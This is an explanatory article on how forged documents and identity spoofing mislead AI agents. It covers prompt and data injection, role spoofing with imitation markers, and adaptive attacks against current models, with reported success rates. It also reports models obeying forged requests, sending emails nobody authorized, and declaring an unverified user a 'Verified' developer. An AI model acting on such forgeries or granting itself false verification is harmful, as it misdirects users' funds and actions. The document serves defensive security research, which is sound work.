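# Forged trusted-source documents and AI agents: how identity spoofing works and what source authentication can do

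## What an agent sees when it opens a linked document

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside material, such as emails, files and web pages, and take actions for a user, such as sending a message or changing a payment. Other people write most of what an agent reads, and some of them may want to misuse the agent. One way they can try is identity spoofing, in which an attacker presents material as if it came from someone else, such as a bank, a colleague or the agent's own user. Forged letters and phishing emails have long deceived people in the same way. An agent can act on a forged document immediately, sometimes before any person has looked at it.

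Whether a system should act on a request depends partly on who made it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a funds transfer, which is routine when a manager requests it but potentially catastrophic when a stranger does.

For example, a user asks an agent to deal with the week's account notices. One of them is an email that links to a document in the bank's name. According to the document, the account details for one of the user's regular payments have changed, and the new details follow. The agent can read the user's mail, open web pages, and view and edit the user's regular payments. The document may be genuine or forged.

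### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. Ordinary software around it, the runtime, passes it text and carries out its requests. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only outputs a request in a fixed format; the developer's software or Anthropic's servers then perform the operation and return the result. For the account notices, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

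1. The runtime assembles the first input: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call, in this case a request for the week's emails from the bank.
3. The runtime fetches the emails, adds their text to the input and sends the whole input to the model again.
4. The model outputs a call to open the link in one of the notices. The runtime fetches the document and adds its text as well.
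5. The model outputs a call to replace the old account details with the new ones, and the runtime makes the change. Or the model outputs a message to the user, and the loop ends.

This mechanism doesn't require a pause before step 5. Developers can add one, and OpenAI often does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* mentions requests for confirmation before an agent sends an email or completes a purchase. Without such a pause, an agent can take many actions between the user's request and the final reply. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's programming agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

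### One stream of text

Each pass through the loop lengthens the input. In Codex, Bolin explains, the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one and ends with the latest tool result. Software converts all of it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form, and the model generates more tokens from that sequence. The bank document therefore reaches the model in the same sequence as the developer's rules and the user's request, whereas a person would have opened it in a separate window with an address bar.

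Markers divide the stream into parts, each with a role, such as system, user or tool output, that indicates how much weight the model should give the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. The model may use them as information, but it should ignore any instructions in them unless a party with authority, such as the user, has delegated authority to them. OpenAI gives a tool result its own role, whereas developers who follow Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* return it in a message with the role "user", inside a block that identifies it as a tool result.

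Under both schemes, the markers identify the channel a text came through but not who wrote it. A genuine letter from the bank and a forged one both arrive as output from the same web tool, with the same markers around them. The markers are also less reliable than they look, because models often misjudge whose words they are processing. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, so that text from a web form never runs as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such partition because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that training it to respect a boundary does not build one into the underlying technology.

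Long tasks can make it even harder to tell where a piece of text came from. A model can take in only so much text at once. Bolin reports that in an early version of Codex, the user could enter a command to have the model summarise a long conversation, and Codex then used the summary as the new input. A claim from the bank document could then reappear in the model's own summary, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

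Runtimes may not give the model all the identity information they hold. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four runtimes in the OpenClaw family, open-source systems that connect agents to chat services and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for a message's sender or a list of what the sender was allowed to do. One kept an identifier internally but did not pass it to the model. Another supplied a chat number and a first name, which it had not verified and which several people might share. The four systems are related, and commercial products may well pass on more.

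The agent does not see a source label, which is Siu and colleagues' term for information the runtime supplies, outside the document, about who wrote the document and whether the runtime verified that. In the bank case, even a mail tool that reports senders correctly would not identify who wrote the new account details, because the sender's name applies to the email and the details are on the linked page.

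### What a careful clerk would check

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends asking which controls a human in a similar job should have, and then building those. A careful clerk handling the notices would not change the payment based on the document alone, and could check it in several ways.

| What the clerk would do | What the agent would need |
|---|---|
| Compare the sender's address and the link's web address with those in earlier letters from the bank | Both addresses in its input, and access to older mail |
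| Compare the new details with the payment record and its history | A tool that opens the record |
| Go to the bank's website by the usual route and look for the same notice there | A login, and permission to use it |
| Telephone the bank on a number already on file | A telephone, or some other channel that the notice did not supply |
| Ask the account holder before changing anything | A way to stop and put a question to the user |

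With the tools in the example, the agent could compare the payment record and ask the user. It could also compare the addresses if the runtime includes them in the input. It could not log in to the bank or telephone it, which are the two best checks on the list because a forger of the document does not control either route to the bank.

An agent that can check a document's source may not do so. The check happens only if the model calls for it or the runtime requires it, and the user's request discourages it, since "Deal with the notices" sounds like a wish not to be bothered. OpenAI advises against very broad instructions, such as asking an agent to review one's emails and do whatever is needed, because the latitude makes it easier for malicious content to mislead the model.

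### Three things a forgery can imitate

The bank document imitates an outside party by using the bank's name, and probably its logo and writing style. A model deceived by it still correctly classifies the text as a document from outside, but attributes it to the wrong outside party.

A forged document can also imitate the user. It might include a remark, attributed to the account holder, that approves the change. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) cites a forged quotation from the user as a case of a false sender. Imitating the user is more dangerous than imitating the bank, because the agent is supposed to follow the user's instructions.

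The last and least familiar target is the runtime's own record of who sent what. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, separate trusted from untrusted data within a single tool result. When a mail tool returns an email, the mail service has generated the sender field, but whoever wrote the email fully controls the subject and body. The model receives both kinds of data together as text. If it mistakes part of the body for the mail service's own entry, it will attribute the words to the wrong person, and the clerk's comparison of addresses will then favour the forger. Choi and colleagues assume that the mail service is honest and works correctly, and the sender field can be trusted only if that is true.

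### Four questions about one document

Someone who asks whether the bank document is "genuine" may be asking at least four questions at once: who wrote it, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it is true, and whether its author is allowed to direct this action.

These questions can have different answers for the same document. A forger might take a real letter from the bank and replace only the account number, so the letter is fraudulent even though the bank wrote nearly every word. A bank employee might mistype a digit, so an authentic, unaltered letter sends the money to the wrong place. An anonymous note could contain the correct new details. A digital signature, if there is one, can help establish who wrote the document and whether it was altered, but it doesn't answer the other two questions.

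The last question is authorization, or what a given party may cause to happen. Authentication establishes who a message really comes from, but not what the sender is authorized to do. The bank may inform its customer of a change, but that doesn't mean it may instruct the customer's agent to redirect a payment, let alone do anything else. Whether the agent should update the details depends on how much the user meant to delegate by asking it to "deal with" notices, which the user probably never worked out.

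Siu and colleagues base the agent's decision only on whether the user has the authority for the action and whether the runtime trusts the source of the content containing the request. That works in their test scenarios, where the correct answers assume that a verified colleague may give the agent a task. That assumption doesn't cover a bank, and for the account notices both conditions could hold even though the new account number was wrong.

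### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that lets one party benefit from another's authority is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it proceed, and the billing records were lost.

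According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its own permission, and it could not indicate which it was using at a given moment. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no token for that file to give the compiler.

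The agent with the account notices is in a similar position. It has the user's authority over the payments, but the number it enters in the record comes from the document's author, who has no such authority. The payment system accepts the change because it comes from the account holder's authorized agent. David C argues that a language model is a harder problem than Hardy's compiler, because designers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and the damage.

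The comparison is imperfect. No customer had a legitimate reason to name the billing file, so a rule could have forbidden it without harm. But banks and suppliers do change their account details, and a user who has an agent handle these notices wants it to act on the real ones.

### Instructions and false facts

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They pointed out that an attacker could instead affect someone else's system remotely by planting text in material an application was likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. They wrote that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and demonstrated such attacks on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

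In this original form, the planted text is an instruction. Choi and colleagues use the term more widely, for any case in which outside material changes the agent's behaviour in ways the user did not intend, and they define two kinds. Here, *I* is the instructions from the developer and user, *T* is trusted data such as the sender field, *U* is untrusted data such as the body of an email, and *A* is the attacker's text. The attacker can only put *A* inside *U*. Instruction injection succeeds when the model's output is almost what it would have been if *A* had been in *I*, and data injection succeeds when the output is almost what it would have been if *A* had been in *T*. In data injection, the agent still does the user's task but uses the attacker's data.

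The bank document can succeed without either mistake. Suppose it contains no instructions and doesn't imitate the user or the mail service, but only states that the payment now goes to a different account. The model can correctly treat that statement as a claim in a retrieved document (*A* in *U*) and still act on it. The instruction to act came from the user, who asked the model to deal with the notices, and the forger supplied only the false statement about the account.

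Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe a similar case, in which an emailed request for a travel refund includes a note that the department head has approved it. A filter that searches for smuggled commands would find none, because the request is a problem only if the head did not approve it. OpenAI concedes that, for systems that screen incoming text, detecting a well-developed attack becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Choi and colleagues state that a model must not rely on untrusted data for a sensitive decision without proper validation. But an agent that cannot validate such claims can follow that rule only by ignoring all of them, including, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, real approvals.

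## Why the text of a document cannot prove who wrote it

An agent cannot tell whether the bank's notice is real by reading it more closely. A forger with one genuine letter can copy everything in it and change only the account number. The unfamiliar number does not reveal the forgery, because a genuine notice of a change would also contain a number the agent had never seen. A digital signature in the document is proof only to a reader who already has the signer's public key and good reason to think the key belongs to the bank. Neither can come from the document itself.

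The action a document requests doesn't reveal whether the document is forged. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, took all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks for prompt injection, and described for each a plausible situation in which a real user would want the same action. One task is to change the recipient of a recurring payment, which a tenant may also need to do after a change in billing. They did not measure how often users make such requests legitimately, but a defence that judges a request by the action alone will block some legitimate ones.

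### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account of the problem on Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means ensuring that information flows according to the norms of the context it belongs to. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy, since a patient's diagnosis may properly pass to a doctor, though not to an advertiser.

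According to *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a complete norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender may share the information, such as consent, confidentiality or a court's warrant. One of Nissenbaum's examples is a US health-privacy rule that lets a health organisation give patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist approves. The organisation is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the transmission principle.

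The same parameters can describe what happens when an agent copies new account details from a notice into a payment record.

| Parameter | Genuine notice | Forged notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The bank | Someone using the bank's name |
| Recipient | The user, through the agent | The user, through the agent |
| Subject | The company that receives the regular payment | The same company, but in name only |
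| Information type | The company's new account details | The forger's account details |
| Transmission principle | The company reported a change, and the user asked the agent to deal with the bank's notices | Nobody reported a change, and the user's request did not extend to strangers |

The agent has no access to the right-hand column. Both documents give the values in the middle column, and if those values were true, the change would be proper.

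An attacker can also target the norm instead of the parameters. Nissenbaum judges whether a norm is legitimate by the interests of the people it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. An email can appeal to any of these. In an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a message asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker can make up the same claim to manipulate the agent through its concern for the user's interests.

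### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no rule for reading such messages can avoid both kinds of mistake. Applied to the bank notice, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some set of facts would make the change proper. Here, the main one is that the bank sent the notice.
2. A forger can assert those facts falsely.
3. Without evidence from outside the notice, the agent receives the same input whether the assertion is true or false, so it must treat the two cases alike.
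4. If the agent makes the change, the forgery succeeds. If a stricter rule stops it, the rule also stops the genuine notice.

They prove the last two steps formally. Let *w⁺* be a state of the world in which the company really has moved to the new account, and *w⁻* one in which the account belongs to a forger who has sent exactly the same notice. Let *O(w)* be everything the agent knows when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. If *O(w⁺)* = *O(w⁻)*, the agent makes the change with the same probability *p* in both states. Its chance of carrying out the attack is *p*, and its chance of blocking the genuine change is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. An agent that always makes the same decision on the same input gets one case wrong every time. A more capable model would do no better, because the proof covers every way of turning observations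 into actions.

The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it assumes that such a pair of states exists. Whether one exists in a particular deployment depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix. The abstract's claim that an adversary can "always construct" a suitable context is therefore stronger than the theorem. The support for that claim is an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of circumstances, while each verification method covers only some of them.

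An agent arguably needs to verify only the claims that would justify a dangerous action. An agent that edits regular payments can take few such actions. If it had to confirm every new account number through the bank's own website, the story that came with the number would not matter. This approach works less well for a general email assistant, because almost any reply could commit its user to something.

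The theorem also leaves out how often forgeries arrive and what each mistake costs. Suppose one notice in 1,000 is a forgery, acting on a forgery loses the user $2,000, and blocking a genuine notice costs $5 in late fees. Accepting every notice then costs an average of $2 per notice, and blocking every notice costs about $5. Accepting them all is cheaper until about one notice in 400 is forged, which could happen quickly once forgers learned that the agent accepted everything.

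*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result, from different assumptions. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. No wrapper can give similar prompts similar rewrites, pass safe prompts through unchanged, and also make every output safe. Roughly, a prompt on the border between safe and unsafe is similar to safe prompts that the wrapper leaves unchanged, so the wrapper must leave it unchanged too. Under a further condition, some prompts beyond the border also remain unsafe. This result doesn't apply to a system that can refuse a prompt or send it elsewhere. The theorem of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian still does, because it counts refusing a genuine request as an error, but it stops applying as soon as the agent obtains evidence that differs between the two states.

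### Tests with false claims of approval

To test how current defences handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of business emails that were almost the same in topic, tone and length. The attack version includes one clause with a false claim, stated or implied, that the assistant already has approval to act, but the user has asked only for something like a summary of the inbox. The benign version replaces that clause with a neutral invitation to reply, and the user has asked the assistant to handle replies. The assistant should send an email only in the benign case.

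Detectors, classifiers that score text for signs of an injection, did little better than chance on these emails. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack email higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5, so a detector at 0.43 scores the benign email higher slightly more often than not.

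This result is about existing detectors and doesn't test the theorem, because the two emails differ by a clause that a detector could learn to recognise. A developer could train a detector to flag every claim of prior approval, but it would flag the true claims too, and the theorem would then apply.

The same experiment compared how often a model sent emails before and after safety training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that current safety training may make agents both less useful and less secure, which here means withholding replies the user wanted and sending replies the user had not authorized.

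Attacks adapted to their target succeeded far more often than the original emails. In 150 scenarios where the user had not authorized sending anything, an automated attacker got Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7%, compared with 0.67% for the unadapted emails. The higher figure includes every scenario where any of up to 45 attempts worked, but the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes. Gemini 3 Pro sent an email in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. Most often the attacker impersonated the user, and the agent mistook a stranger's claim about what the user wanted for an instruction from the user. In one case, the model that made this mistake had identified the original email as an injection.

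The target agent could not check claims, and its developer had instructed it to act on its own judgement and not to ask the user before sending. These are the theorem's conditions, so the 96.7% is not an estimate for agents that must ask for confirmation. It does show that a model's success against fixed attack emails is a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who keeps trying.

### What a verified sender leaves open

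The argument's third step can fail when the agent has outside verification. If a trustworthy check shows that the bank did not send the notice, the agent's observations differ between the two states, so it can accept the genuine notice and reject the forgery. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention that such evidence could come from cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user, or a comparison with outside records.

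Proving the sender's identity settles only one of the five parameters. A real colleague can exaggerate a request's urgency or ask for something the user never delegated, so the agent still has to judge whether the request is legitimate. The paper includes three experiments on that judgement.

In one of them, the attacker was supposed to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, without inventing any approval. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure as exploratory because the attacker often broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how well persuasion works without false claims.

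The other two experiments had no attacker. In 300 simulated conversations, the user allowed a particular person to request one kind of action without saying what the permission excluded, and that person later requested something outside it. With no earlier requests to learn from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten legitimate requests from the same person, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out at least 93% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. A history of requests therefore helps an agent infer the limits of a permission, but an attacker who can shape the early exchanges could use that history to stretch those limits.

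In the last experiment, a colleague used one email thread to request both an internal task that the user had delegated, such as creating a ticket, and a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions also said that external messages needed the user's approval, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12% of scenarios, and the other two models never did.

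No theorem implies that these last errors are inevitable. The colleague was genuine, and most of the errors disappeared when the user stated the limit in one explicit sentence. But users seldom state such limits in advance, and reasonable people may disagree about where they lie. In the experiments, the researchers had decided beforehand where the limits were.

### Source authorization as a formal property

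If the text can't show whether a request is authorized, a definition of security has to refer to something besides the text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a property called source authorization. A function *I* takes an action and returns the inputs that served as instructions for it, and a function *L* takes an input and returns its sources. An action violates source authorization if any of its instructions has a source outside *S*<sub>auth</sub>, the set of sources that the system has authenticated.

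In their example, an agent is asked to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page names a payment method, and the agent uses it. Buying the ingredients serves the user's task, but only the user may choose how to pay, so using the page's payment method is a violation.

By the same reasoning, the agent may not copy an account number from the linked bank document, even if the notice is genuine, because the number came from a web page and web pages are outside *S*<sub>auth</sub>. Without exceptions, this rule would also stop an agent from following a recipe that its user had told it to follow. Siu and colleagues' full definition of a secure action therefore allows an unauthenticated source if the action serves the user's task.

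With the exception, the source condition never excludes anything. The full definition already requires, as a separate condition, that every action serve the user's task, and any action that meets this condition qualifies for the exception. The dinner purchase, which the paper describes as a violation, therefore satisfies its formula, as does the change to the regular payment, whether the notice is genuine or forged. The strict version blocks the payment change in both cases and the version with the exception allows it in both, which is the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. To tell the notices apart, the system would have to authenticate the bank and add it to *S*<sub>auth</sub>, and then limit what the bank could direct the agent to do.

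Nobody can yet compute the two functions reliably. Siu and colleagues present them as ideals that real defences approximate, and say that finding which inputs caused a model's action is an open problem. They also note that their definition requires a yes-or-no answer, although influence comes in degrees.

### Integrity labels

Restricting data based on its source, regardless of its content, is a much older idea than language models. Kenneth Biba described his integrity model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), as part of a project to build a secure computer for the US Air Force. Military secrecy levels reflect the damage that disclosure could do, and Biba added integrity levels to reflect the damage that improper changes could do. A table of transport routes, for example, might be public but still need strong protection against tampering.

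Let *il(x)* be the integrity level of a program or file *x*. Under the report's strictest policy, a program *s* may read a file *o* only if *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)*, and may change it only if *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)*. If *s* reads *o₁* and then writes to *o₂*, then *il(o₂)* ≤ *il(s)* ≤ *il(o₁)*. The same holds at each later step, so information can never move from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs handle it. Enforcing the policy doesn't require anyone to determine whether the information is malicious.

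For the bank notice, suppose the linked web page has a low level and the payment record a high one. Under the strict policy, an agent that can edit the record cannot open the page. A second policy, the low-water mark, lets the agent open the page but then lowers the agent's level to match, so the agent can't edit the record until someone restarts it. MITRE says this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs. A third, the ring policy, lets the agent read anything and still edit the record, but makes whoever programmed the agent responsible for validating what it reads. This is roughly the situation of an agent that can open any link and change its user's payments.

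The strict and low-water-mark policies block both the forgery and the genuine notice. Systems that track provenance are less restrictive because they label pieces of data separately, so one untrusted page doesn't limit everything the agent does. To let the genuine notice through, someone would have to give it a higher trust level than an ordinary web page. Siu and colleagues use source labels this way in SudoBench, where cases that call for opposite answers look identical to the model without those labels.

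MITRE states that the guarantee holds only to the extent that integrity levels "are properly assigned". In the model, people and procedures outside the computer assign these levels. If they gave the forged notice the bank's level, the agent could copy the forger's account number into the payment record without breaking any of the rules.

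## Experiments on how language models judge who is speaking

When nobody has assigned integrity levels to what an agent reads, the language model has to infer whose words it is reading. Some experiments test whether models can tell the user's words from a tool's output. Others test how much weight models give to a claim attributed to an outside source, such as a newspaper or a government office. A forged bank document relies mainly on the weight models give to the bank's name.

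### Measuring the role a model perceives

A model that obeys a planted instruction may have misidentified it as the user's, or it may have identified it as outside text and obeyed anyway. The model's behaviour doesn't show which happened. To separate these explanations, Ye and colleagues examined the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a property of a token from its hidden state, in this case the token's role.

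To train the probe, Ye and colleagues put identical passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's own reasoning. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn only how the tags change the hidden states. In real conversations, user messages also sound like requests, so the probe might learn to recognize that style instead of the tags. Ye and colleagues define a token's "Userness" as the probability *P*(user | *h<sub>t</sub>*), where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the hidden state of token *t*, and they define similar measures for the other roles.

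The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. When they put the users' messages inside tool tags, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the corresponding measure for tool output never exceeded 20%. If the tags had determined who the models judged to be speaking, Userness would have been near zero.

The probe had learned only the internal signal that tags produce, so user-style text must produce much the same signal without the tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in one internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when tag and style conflict. They call this role confusion.

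One experiment tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks by having an agent summarise web pages that each contained a request to upload a private file. The request stayed the same, but the text around it varied across 212 templates, some of which attributed the request to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship held after controlling for the role each template claimed. This is still a correlation, since changes in the surrounding text might raise both Userness and obedience without one causing the other.

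Ye and colleagues got better causal evidence from an experiment on attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning instead of the user. When another model rephrased the same arguments without the target model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's estimate that the text was the model's own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. The quality of the argument mattered little, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

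Ye and colleagues infer that models which resist known attacks do so mostly by recognising familiar patterns rather than tracking where text came from. That would help explain why Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adapted emails succeeded so much more often than their fixed ones. But the probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better.

### Content cues and structural cues

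The markers between messages are special tokens that a tool cannot produce, because the software converts any imitation in a tool's output into ordinary text. To identify a message's role, a model therefore only needs to find the latest genuine marker and read the role beside it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) constructed a two-layer network that provably follows this rule. They argue that real models learn other rules because those rules give the same answers in normal conversations. For example, a model that judges by style will almost never be wrong unless someone tries to deceive it.

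The researchers tested two such rules separately by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. One set of conversations had misleading content but no imitation markers. The other had imitation markers around random text, so that style gave no clue to the source. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading content but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about content. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore doesn't hold for every model. The results also depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

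Training a model to resist one kind of false cue, either misleading content or imitation markers, did little to help it resist the other. Qwen3.5-27B initially got every misleading case wrong. After training on misleading content, it got all the new content cases right, but it still failed every time on imitations of its own markers and reached only 36.2% accuracy on imitations of other formats. Training on imitation markers instead fixed the imitation cases but left accuracy on the content cases at zero.

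Edelman and colleagues use the term role spoofing for attacks that make a model treat outside text as a message from the user. Their attacks combine content that resembles a user's message with imitations of the structure around it. Using tasks from AgentDojo, they compared how often a model carried out a request placed inside a tool result with how often it carried out the same request from the real user. A ratio of 100% means the forged request worked as well as the genuine one.

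| Model | Ratio of forged to genuine | Followed when forged | Followed when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio isolates the effect of who appears to be making the request. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of these requests regardless of the apparent sender, presumably because many looked harmful, but it carried out forged requests no less often than the user's own. The ratio's excess over 100% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the model obeys forgeries more readily than its user.

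These ratios assume that the attacker can place any text in a tool result and that the tool neutralises none of it. Many real tools alter certain characters in the text they return. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with such restrictions on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In AgentDojo's default output format, GPT-5.4 still followed forged requests 86.6% as often as genuine ones, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. In another common format, it worked on both, with ratios of 82.6% and 83.6%. Ordinary handling of tool output therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on the format and the model.

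### Where an instruction appears

An instruction's position can also affect whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name, and varied only how each instruction was presented. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%.

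The system role gave less protection than its rank suggests. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the system message (the developer message in OpenAI's gpt-oss models) won less often than the same text in a labelled user message, in every model tested. In a related result, Ye and colleagues' probe measure for system text fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the input, and adding system tags did not restore it.

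A developer who writes "ask before changing a payment" at the top of an agent's instructions can't rely on the position or the role to make the agent follow that rule over a conflicting instruction. The user may not learn of the conflict either. Laddha and colleagues used a keyword count and found that at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. The largest model in the study had 122 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may do better.

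A model might correctly perceive who is speaking and still not act on it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts between the system message and the user, even though the researchers could read a signal about how to resolve the conflict from the model's internal states. Of the eight models they tested, some treated the system channel as a sign of authority, while others showed little sensitivity to it.

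### Detecting role spoofing

The runtime always has a record of which channel a piece of text came through, so defenders can check for role confusion by comparing that record with the role the model assigns to the text. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage, which worked until the attacker anticipated the question. Gemma 4 31B then named a sender other than the tool for almost none of the attacks, and Qwen3.5-27B did so for only 25%.

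They then trained linear probes to estimate, for each token, whether the model treats it as tool output. Unlike Ye and colleagues, who used single passages, they trained the probes on whole conversations, which they filled with random tokens so that the probes could not rely on style. If the probes classify any token in a tool result as something other than tool output, the system flags the result.

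For both models, the probes caught more than 99% of successful attacks with no false alarms. The clean test set had 2,156 samples, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 700. That may matter for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn. In a further comparison, with the threshold set to allow 0.1% false alarms, the probes caught all 1,000 attacked conversations and flagged none of 1,000 clean ones. They also caught every attack that the direct question had missed. However, nobody had designed those attacks to evade the probes, and an attacker might find a way to do so.

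Running such a detector requires access to the model's internal states, which for a commercial model usually only the provider has. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

The more basic limitation is that the detector finds only role spoofing. If a forged notice imitates the bank but not a role, the detector would correctly not flag it, even as the agent copied the forger's account number.

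### When a model devises its own identity check

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined what happens when a model writes its own test of a user's identity. All five models refused to accept a user's claim to be one of their developers on the claim alone. The user then asked each model to write questions that only a developer could answer. The researchers prepared detailed technical answers, drawn partly from public documentation, and supplied no credentials.

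Claude declined to write the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said they could show only knowledge, and it concluded that it could not verify the user. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 marked the answers and declared the user "Verified", and Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim. In these three cases, the same model set the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and announced the result. Harder questions would not have fixed this, because a stranger can learn the answers or get them from another model.

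When Abbas and Xu then asked whether the new status changed what the user could access, Qwen and Mistral both answered that it gave no new privileges. Llama's answers included purported details of its own settings and infrastructure, some of which didn't match the computer it was running on, but it still refused requests for server names and keys. Misjudging who a user is is therefore a different failure from a breach of access controls.

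The study is small, with one outcome reported for each of five models and no success rates. A model's statements about its own permissions are also weak evidence of what it would do with real tools. The verdict becomes dangerous in practice if software saves it. An agent that summarised such a conversation could carry "verified developer" into a later task, where nothing would show that the label came from the model itself. Abbas and Xu recommend that only a component outside the model be able to create or change a record of identity. The same rule would apply to an agent that questioned a supposed bank employee by email and noted that the answers seemed right.

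### Which named sources models favour

A document from an outside party can influence an agent even when the agent isn't confused about roles. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured claims from government agencies most, then those from newspapers, then those from private individuals and social media users. All the models also favoured a claim with a named source over one without.

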